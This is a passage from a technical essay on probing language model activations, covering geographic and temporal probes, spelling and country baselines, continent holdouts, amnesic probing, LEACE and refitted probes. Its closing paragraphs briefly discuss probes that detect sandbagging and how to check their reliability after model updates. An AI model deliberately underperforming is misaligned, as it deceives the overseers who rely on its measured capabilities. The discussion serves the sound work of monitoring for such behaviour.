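| World places | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

Spelling reveals a lot about where world and US places are, but the probes score well above the floor set by spelling alone, so the activations must contain knowledge that is not in the characters of the name. The activations for New York places may not contain such knowledge. The larger model scores 0.36, within the floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model scores 0.22, below that interval. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of single cities, because the largest model did relatively best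 on New York. That model may only have been better at using the borough names and numbers.

The floor for songs, films and books is probably low because the split holds out whole creators, so a spelling cue such as an artist's name cannot help on the test set. The probe still reached 0.89, which makes this one of the strongest of the six results.

### Countries without a map

Gurnee and Tegmark's main worry was country membership rather than spelling. Suppose the network stores no coordinates, only a separate direction for each country that indicates whether a place is in it. A ridge probe could then give each direction a weight equal to the country's average latitude. It would put every French place at the centre of France and every Kenyan place at the centre of Kenya. The result would look like a world map, but all of the geography would come from the probe's training labels.

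Barenholtz calculated how well such a probe could do. His oracle uses each test place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than that of any probe in the study by Gurnee and Tegmark. Only 3 or 4% of the variance in the coordinates lies within countries, so an R² of 0.91 cannot show that a network stores more than country membership.

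For historical figures, an oracle given only the century of death reaches an R² of 1.00 after rounding. The death years span nearly 3,000 years with a standard deviation of roughly 450, so their variance is about 200,000. If deaths are spread evenly through a century, the variance within it is 100²/12, or about 830. Differences within a century therefore account for only about 0.4% of the total variance.

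Unlike the spelling floor, the oracle includes geographic knowledge. Nobody can tell from the characters alone that the Caspian Sea is in Asia, and a network that puts thousands of obscure places in the right country has learned a good deal of geography. But it could do this without having a map, which would also represent that Kenya is closer to Ethiopia than to Peru.

### Holding out countries and centuries

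If the probe learns only one position per country, it should fail on a country that was missing from its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained a series of probes, each with one block of the data left out. Depending on the dataset, a block was a country, US state, New York borough, century, decade or year.

Gurnee and Tegmark scored these tests by proximity error. For each place, this is the fraction of all predictions that land closer to the place's true position than its own prediction does. Suppose the probe puts Lyon 400 km from its true position, and 240 of 8,000 predictions land closer. Lyon's proximity error is then 240/8,000, or 0.03. Random predictions would average 0.5. They prefer this measure to distance in kilometres because a 500 km error matters much more on the crowded US East Coast than in Siberia.

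The table gives the error for Llama-2-70B, averaged over blocks, so a small country counts as much as a large one.

| Dataset | Block held out | Error with the block in training | Error with the block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
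| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

For world places, the error more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5, so the probe must have captured some information that carries over to countries outside its training data. For dates, holding out a block hardly changed the error. For New York, the error came close to chance, which is consistent with the high spelling floor there.

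In plots of the predictions, held-out countries tended to lie in the right direction from the centre of the training data, but not at the right distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They add that the network could still have a hierarchy of membership features. With France held out, for example, a probe could still learn a weight for "western Europe" from Spain, Belgium and Germany. It would then put French places in roughly the right region, which would be enough for an error far below 0.5.

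Gurnee and Tegmark also held out whole types of name to check whether the network uses different directions for the latitudes of cities and lakes. For world places, the error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the probe mostly works across types. But a probe tested on a Kenyan lake may have been trained on Kenyan cities, so this test doesn't show whether the probe relies on country membership.

### Word vectors and article vectors

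A network could learn regions and periods just from which words appear together. Names of Australian places often occur near "Australian", and names of people who died in the 1300s appear in texts with medieval vocabulary. Barenholtz tested how well such patterns predict places and dates by replacing the activations with static embeddings, averaged over the words in each name. He used the same names, the same split and a ridge probe. Depending on the embeddings, R² was between 0.50 and 0.59 for world places and between 0.42 and 0.57 for death years.

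He also looked for words whose vectors are most similar to those of places at the edges of the map. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", names of western places to "ucla" and "purdue", and names of southern places to "dengue" and "mozambican". A linear probe can combine thousands of such associations into a coordinate, even though none of these words gives one by itself.

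These scores are no better than Garg's spelling floors, even though the embeddings were trained on billions of words. The comparison is only approximate, because Garg also tried nonlinear models and Barenholtz had to leave out names with no known words. Averaging also loses a lot of information. For instance, the Swiss town of Fully would get the vector of the English word "fully".

To avoid this problem, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a static vector for each Wikipedia article, so the town of Fully has its own vector. It learns each vector from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The next table compares these entity vectors with two language models, using only the names that have an entity vector. Pairs of numbers are for latitude and longitude, and r is the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's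 average.

| Representation | R², places | r within countries | Median error, places | R², death year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
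| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The entity vectors are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B on death years, but Llama-2 is clearly better on places, where its median error is less than a third of theirs. R² obscures much of this difference because a few places predicted on the wrong continent can lower it more than thousands of small improvements raise it. Pythia-2.8B, for example, has about the same R² as the entity vectors but half their median error, so its typical prediction must be closer and its worst errors larger.

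The entity vectors also have two advantages in this comparison. Each vector is already matched to a specific place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to infer from the text which one a name refers to. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, which is the source of the place names. Barenholtz therefore presents them only as proof that fixed word associations can support most of the probe's score once the entity has been identified, and he does not conclude that language models lack a map.

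Much of what the network does here is identify the entity a name refers to. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's input embeddings over the tokens of each name, R² was 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as for static embeddings. Both rose to 0.88 in later layers.

### Order within countries

A map should also show where places lie inside a country. With Llama-2-7B, r within countries was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude over the test places with a GloVe vector. When Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for its true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude, even though places in the same country now all had the same prediction. Evidently, the original probe's errors about the country lowered R² more than its ordering of places inside countries raised it.

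However, 96% of the variance is between countries, so that probe's weights mostly serve to tell countries apart and can add noise to the order within them. Barenholtz therefore removed the part of the activations that country membership predicts linearly and fitted a new probe to the rest. R² fell to almost zero, but r within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The activations thus hold more local geography than the first probe extracted. Removing what GloVe could also predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so part of this information overlaps with word statistics.

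Country labels also cannot explain Llama-2-70B's R² of 0.86 on the US dataset, where all the places are in one country. States could play the same role, though, and there is some evidence that they do. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) developed a probe that searches for the functions of a place's coordinates that are easiest to read linearly. In Llama-2-7B it found many such functions, some of them more readable than latitude or longitude. After a rotation that makes each function close to zero over most of the map, many were concentrated on a single state. The functions found for release dates similarly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s.

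Modell also added vectors along the curve that represents time, which changed the release years the model gave. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) reported that intervening on spatial representations in two smaller models affected next-word prediction. Probes and holdouts cannot provide this causal evidence.

### How word statistics can form a map

Superficial statistics may be harder to separate from representations of the real world than Gurnee and Tegmark imply by asking which a language model learns. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assume that how often two place names occur together, relative to their overall frequencies, depends only on the distance between the places. They prove that if the places are evenly spaced along a ring, each principal component of word vectors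 trained on such text is a sine or cosine wave over the positions, and the slowest waves have the most variance.

A linear probe can rebuild a coordinate from these waves. For a coordinate x that runs from −1 to 1,

x = (2/π)[sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …]

The slowest wave alone gives an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61. Two waves give 0.76 and three give 0.83. A probe can therefore score high using only a few high-variance components, which are also the ones ridge regression shrinks least.

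Karkada and colleagues compared the theory's predictions for the 48 contiguous US states with word embeddings and language models. They matched well, and the leading components varied slowly across the map. The pattern also doesn't depend on a few pairs of names. When the researchers deleted the co-occurrences of month names from Wikipedia's statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carry the same information.

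On this account, the word statistics themselves contain a map, so a network's map is still a map if it comes from those statistics. But that origin weakens the claim that the network had to work the map out. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function can extract it from the network's input data. They note that co-occurrence counts may already contain a linear model of geography, and consider Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence insufficient on this point. Barenholtz's results provide part of the missing evidence. Fixed word associations support much of the decoding, but even entity vectors don't reach Llama-2-7B's precision on places.

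The waves also make Modell's result less decisive. Adding enough waves together produces a bump over one part of the map, so a probe can read region membership from a layer that represents position smoothly. The rotation favours such bumps, but it would not by itself align them with state borders, so the alignment is still a sign that the network represents states as units.

### Holding out continents

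The evidence for the map looks much weaker with Barenholtz's holdouts than with the original ones. He held out each of five continents in turn and pooled the predictions. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. R² was also negative for every other representation, including the entity vectors (−0.03 and −0.68).

Part of the contrast with the country holdouts comes from the metric. Proximity error can be low even when a prediction is hundreds of kilometres off, as long as it is in the right region. R² counts the full squared distance, and it compares the probe with the average of all the places, including those on the missing continent, which can't be calculated from the probe's training data. Suppose there are five groups of equal size, and one group's average lies a distance d from the overall average. The other four then average d/4 on the opposite side, so always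 predicting the training mean misses by 1.25d. If nearly all the variance lies between groups, this prediction has an R² of 1 − 1.25², or −0.56. Continents differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Llama-2's −0.64 for longitude is about what a probe with no information would score.

The size of the held-out group also matters. When France is missing, the probe can still learn from neighbouring countries that share its languages, institutions and history. Holding out the Americas removes almost a third of the places, including nearly all those far west of Europe and Africa. The probe must then extrapolate to longitudes that hardly occur in its training data, and Llama-2's median longitude error for the Americas was 152 degrees. The median error was only 6.5 degrees for the latitudes of Asia, which overlap with those of Europe, Africa and North America.

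The death years show the effect of extrapolation more cleanly. Barenholtz divided them into five periods with nearly equal numbers of people and held out each period in turn. The table gives median errors in years.

| Period held out | GloVe | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 644 | 509 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 174 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 156 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 183 | 97 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 398 | 337 |
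| None (random split) | 174 | 101 |

Errors are several times larger for the first and last periods, which lie outside the training range. The middle period is not very informative, because always answering 1492 would be off by at most about 107 years for anyone in it. For the periods on either side of it, Llama-2 did nearly as well as under a random split, which agrees with the century holdouts, but the same was true of GloVe. Success on a held-out century therefore shows that a representation changes smoothly over time, as averaged word vectors already do.

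Over all five periods, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2, 0.11 for Pythia, −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the entity vectors. A constant answer could score as low as −0.56, so the language models' scores are better than they look. They also outscored the entity vectors, which had matched Llama-2 under a random split.

A linear probe can fail on a continent left out of training even if the layer's geometry reflects every distance correctly, so failing to extrapolate does not prove that there is no map. Suppose a layer stores position x as a single wave, sin(πx), and the training places all lie between −½ and ½, where the wave rises. A place at 0.9 has the value 0.31, the same as a place at 0.1, so the probe puts it near the centre. More waves would distinguish the two places, but the training data would not determine how to weight them beyond ½.

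Neither test settles whether a model has a map, because the continent test is too hard and the country test is too easy. The largest model Barenholtz tested was Llama-2-7B, and larger models may generalise better. He suggests testing items whose described place or date conflicts with their names and usual associations. For instance, a text might put a town with a French name in the Australian outback. If the probe placed the town in Australia, associations with its name could not explain the result, but the word "Australian" in the text still could.

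## Whether the network uses what the probe finds

Even if Llama-2's activations contained an accurate map of the world, the map could have no effect on the model's output, because a network can compute information that its later steps don't use.

Suppose a layer computes two numbers, a and b, and the next step calculates the output from a alone. A ridge probe for b has an R² of 1, although the output doesn't depend on b. If we change that step so that it uses only b instead, the layer's activations stay the same, and so does the score of any probe fitted to them. A sequence split, a control task or a floor can't distinguish the two networks either, because they use only inputs, activations and labels, and the networks differ only after the probed layer.

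Transformer activations probably often contain information that the network doesn't use. Each layer adds its result to the activation it receives instead of replacing that activation, so information about a word can reach the last layer simply because no layer has removed it.

### Properties a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) ran some of the first careful tests in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs.

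Probes for tense did about equally well whether the network had past-tense or ordinary training. For a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence, accuracy was 82.8% and 82.9% respectively, with chance at 50%. Results were similar for whether the subject or the object was singular. The probes couldn't have done this by memorising words, because the words that expressed the property differed between their training and test data.

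Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, again with hardly any difference between the two kinds of training. They also trained networks to compare the first letters of two strings, after inserting the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, though less well when the network's activations had fewer dimensions, so a network with spare capacity apparently keeps some information that its task doesn't need.

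### Amnesic probing

Researchers can test whether a network needs a property by removing that property from its activations and checking whether its behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe, projected its directions out of the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always giving the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the reduced activations. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

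The table gives percentages for BERT's last layer. With nothing removed, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly, because in this version of the test it could see the word it had to predict. The count of directions includes overlaps.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
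| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could decode phrase boundaries well, but removing the boundary information did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the network was about 0.09, although six points are too few to establish much.

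The effect of removing part-of-speech information also made grammatical sense. When the word to be predicted was hidden, BERT's accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say".

Repeated projection is a blunt tool, however. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment for three of the properties. For two of them, removing random directions now did more damage than removing the probe's. They also tried two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes, for each category, the difference between its average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. These are their results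 for fine part of speech:

| Method | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

The newer methods support the original conclusion that BERT's word predictions depend on part of speech, but they find a drop of 23 to 29 percentage points instead of about 80. Most of the original drop probably came from unintended damage to other information.

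### Syntax probes and grammatical behaviour

If language models rely on the sentence structure that probes recover, we might expect models with better probe scores to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on which. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, where the two sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical point. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. In one pair, the sentences begin "The guests who conceal every waiter" and continue with either "donate" or "donates".

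None of the three probe scores significantly predicted a model's accuracy on the full benchmark. The best one explained about 5% of the variance between models after adjustment. Across thirteen grammatical phenomena, two of the probes significantly predicted accuracy on agreement between pronouns such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to, and there were no other significant relationships. This one may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on word meanings significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms.

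Looking at individual sentences did not help much. For some of the hardest pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the one link that mattered, such as the link between "guests" and "donate". In three of four such sets, whether the probe found the link matched whether the model passed the test in only 40 to 60% of cases for most models.

These results are a reason not to use a probe score as a measure of grammatical ability, but they don't show that the models ignore sentence structure. Most models had similar overall scores on both measures, and with only 32 models, a weak relationship would be hard to detect. The models could also all depend on sentence structure to the same degree, in which case differences in how easily a linear probe reads it would not predict differences in grammatical ability.

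### Bracket depth and attention

Sharma and colleagues could test more directly whether their networks used what the probe found, because they knew what the networks had to compute. The networks predicted the next token in strings with at least 20 kinds of bracket. A network can use attention, the step in which a token's activation takes in information from other tokens, to find the bracket it has to close.

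In four harder versions of the task, the ridge probe for depth had an R² between 0.71 and 0.89. Removing the probe's direction did not change the networks' accuracy. When the researchers instead blocked attention from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match, accuracy on pairs at least ten tokens apart fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection.

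Sharma and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers remove information to see what happens without it, and use patching to test whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues changed an opening bracket so that the network chose the wrong closing one, then restored the original activation at the closing position. Restoring it before the second layer's attention step never corrected the answer, while restoring it afterwards always did. The second result was guaranteed, since everything the network computes after that point depends only on the restored activation. The first result is informative because it shows that the bracket's identity had not reached the closing position before that step.

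The evidence against the network using depth is less clear than the evidence for attention. The researchers fitted the probe to activations after the final layer, where the network has already found the matching bracket. Removing a direction there can show only whether the output step uses it. In another test, they removed probe directions from the vectors that determine where attention goes, and attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the information that appeared unused therefore seems to help direct attention, although they report no comparison with random directions for this test.

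### When the probe can simply be refitted

Removing a probe's direction from a network's activations doesn't test whether the network needs a property unless the removal also erases that property. *Refit the Probe* checked this by training a new probe on the altered activations. The new probe's accuracy was 100% in a transformer that tracked bracket depth, the same as before the removal, and 98.8% in a Mamba network that tracked parity, compared with 98.7% before.

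The behavioural results were therefore misleading. Removing one direction lowered the transformer's accuracy on bracket depth by nearly a third, even though depth was still fully readable. For parity and for the arrangement of three objects, the loss was never more than 4.9%. The networks almost certainly needed the information in their last layers, where the directions came from, because they had been trained to output these properties. Yet a loss that small would usually count as evidence that they did not need the property.

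The networks lost most of their accuracy when the study repeatedly removed the directions the probe found, up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. For parity and arrangement, the loss was 78 to 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. For bracket depth, removing 100 random directions was also destructive, so removing 32 gives a fairer comparison. At that number, the transformer lost 83% without the probe's directions and 4% without random ones.

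The ridge solution, W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, shows why removing the probe's own direction often doesn't make a refitted probe fail. For a single numerical property, the weights are zero at every λ if AᵀY is zero, meaning that no column of the activations covaries with the property. We therefore have to remove the direction c = AᵀY. Projecting it out changes A to A(I − ccᵀ/‖c‖²), and the new covariance is c − c = 0. The probe's direction W usually differs from c because the inverse matrix changes the relative size of c's components, so removing only W usually leaves some covariance.

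Suppose a property y with variance 1 is stored twice, once with noise of variance 0.1 and once with noise of variance 1. A least-squares probe weights the two copies in the ratio 10 to 1 and has an R² of 0.92. If we remove the direction of its weights, a refitted probe still has an R² of 0.45, because the noisier copy is largely intact. The covariance direction weights both copies equally, so removing it leaves only the difference between the two noises, and R² falls to 0.

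As λ grows, the direction of W approaches that of AᵀY, which may help explain why Emneby and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made probe directions more faithful, up to a point. For a property with two categories, AᵀY is proportional to the difference between the average activations of the two categories. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked single neurons by this difference and by two methods based on probes. Ranking by the difference was better at finding neurons that, when altered, changed the model's word predictions with respect to the property, though it was not the best ranking for decoding. The neurons that encoded a property overlapped only partly with those the model used for it.

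Copies of the property can also survive elsewhere in the network. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. If removing a property at an early layer leaves the output unchanged, that may only mean that the network recomputed the property.

Even removing all the information a linear probe can find may not show whether the network uses that information. In one of the Mamba networks that tracked parity, removing 23 directions lowered a refitted probe's accuracy to 51.4%, practically chance, but the network still solved the task. The parity may have survived in a nonlinear form. In larger pretrained networks, even removing 256 directions brought a refitted probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

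### Removing features that only correlate with the property

An intervention can also remove too much. Suppose a layer stores a property y and another feature m, and the network uses only m. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. As long as m is intact, a linear probe can predict y from m with an R² of 0.36, so no method can make y linearly unreadable without altering m.

The covariance direction here has weights 1 for y and 0.6 for m. After we project this direction out, the position that held m holds about 0.74m − 0.44y, which has a correlation of only 0.8 with the original m. The network's performance will suffer, and it will look as though the network had used y, although its output depends on y only because of the intervention.

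Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that this happens with real text. They trained classifiers only on examples in which a certain property had the same value, so that the classifiers would not use it. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was whether a sentence contained a negation such as "never". They then applied the repeated projection from amnesic probing, using data in which the property and the correct answer were correlated. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation they tried, so someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that it used negation.

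They also proved that a common type of linear probe can give weight to such correlated features even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, so a high probe score doesn't rule this out. In a test with artificial data, stopping the removal early also backfired, because by the time accuracy began to drop, the classifier depended more on the unwanted property than it had at the start.

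The best precaution is to fit and test the removal on data in which the property is not correlated with other features the task needs. This is practical for bracket strings and templates but much harder for ordinary text, where tense, topic and style tend to vary together. As a different check, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels after the removal and retrained its output step. Word prediction recovered to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations. There it reached only 74%, so the removal had evidently destroyed other information as well. But adding labels to intact activations also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so recovery can come partly from the extra information and training.

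### Activations the network never produces

An intervention may give a network's later layers activations very different from those they were trained on. Suppose the activations along a direction have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Setting them all to zero removes the differences between inputs, but also moves the mean by ten standard deviations. Setting them all to 10 removes the same information without moving the mean.

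Removing many directions distorts the activations more. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between activations before and after removal, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For fine part of speech, repeated projection lowered the similarity to 0.37, while LEACE kept it at about 0.9. If the network fails on activations that hardly resemble the originals, the failure is only weak evidence that it uses the property.

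Removing random directions is the usual control, but it often changes the activations by a different amount than removing the probe's direction does. In most of the networks in *Refit the Probe*, the probe's direction carried tens of times as much variance as a random one, so the study also removed random directions with nearly the same variance as the probe's. This reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4% of its value, so the size of the change alone does not explain the damage from removing the probe's direction. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which tests claims about how models explain their own answers, draws its random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations.

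Conversely, removing a probe's direction can change the activations too little to show whether the network uses it. After a probe is fitted to standardised columns, converting its weights back to the original units divides each one by the column's standard deviation, which favours columns that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba network, the resulting direction for parity carried no more variance than a random direction. Removing it hardly changed the activations and lowered the network's accuracy by 0.02%.

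Patching uses activations from real runs, but patching only part of an activation can still create unnatural combinations. *Refit the Probe* cites Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that such a patch can change the output through a normally dormant pathway. The output then changes as if the network used the patched feature, although the network does not normally use it.

### Reading the result of an intervention

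A probe score connects the activations to a property, and an intervention connects them to the network's behaviour. To interpret a removal, we need both the behaviour and a refitted probe:

| Refitted probe | Network's behaviour | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Still finds the property | Unchanged | Nothing about whether the network needs the property |
| Still finds the property | Worse than after matched random removal | The network depends on something in those directions |
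| At chance | Unchanged | This behaviour does not need the property in linear form at this layer |
| At chance | Worse than after matched random removal | The network needs the property or something correlated with it |

The last result is the strongest evidence of use, especially if restoring the property also restores the behaviour. But it applies only to the inputs and behaviour tested, and it doesn't show where the network does the relevant computation. In a 12-layer language model fine-tuned to track bracket depth, *Refit the Probe* found that the probe was most accurate at the last layer, but removing its direction did the most damage four layers earlier.

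Networks trained on the same task can also solve it differently. Sharma and colleagues repeated their tests on a simple grammar task in which a verb had to agree with its subject. Blocking one attention connection in the second layer reduced three networks' performance to chance. A fourth network also carried some of the information through the first layer, so they had to block both routes.

Researchers who only want a probe to predict something can reasonably ignore whether the network uses what the probe finds. A probe that detects sandbagging, for example, is useful if it is accurate, even if it relies on a by-product that the network doesn't use. Ravichander and colleagues similarly accept that probes can show what information another system could extract from a representation, however that information got there. For these purposes, the relevant evidence is the probe's score on new data,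 and a failed ablation doesn't count against the probe.

Accurate predictions on current data don't make a probe reliable under new conditions. If the probe reads a by-product the network doesn't use, further training could change the network's behaviour without changing the by-product, or remove the by-product without changing the behaviour. A probe that reads a feature the network uses may be somewhat more reliable, but that feature's relationship to the property being predicted can also change. Developers of a sandbagging probe would therefore learn more about its reliability by testing it on new kinds of conversation, and again after each update to the model, than by removing the probe's direction from the model's activations.
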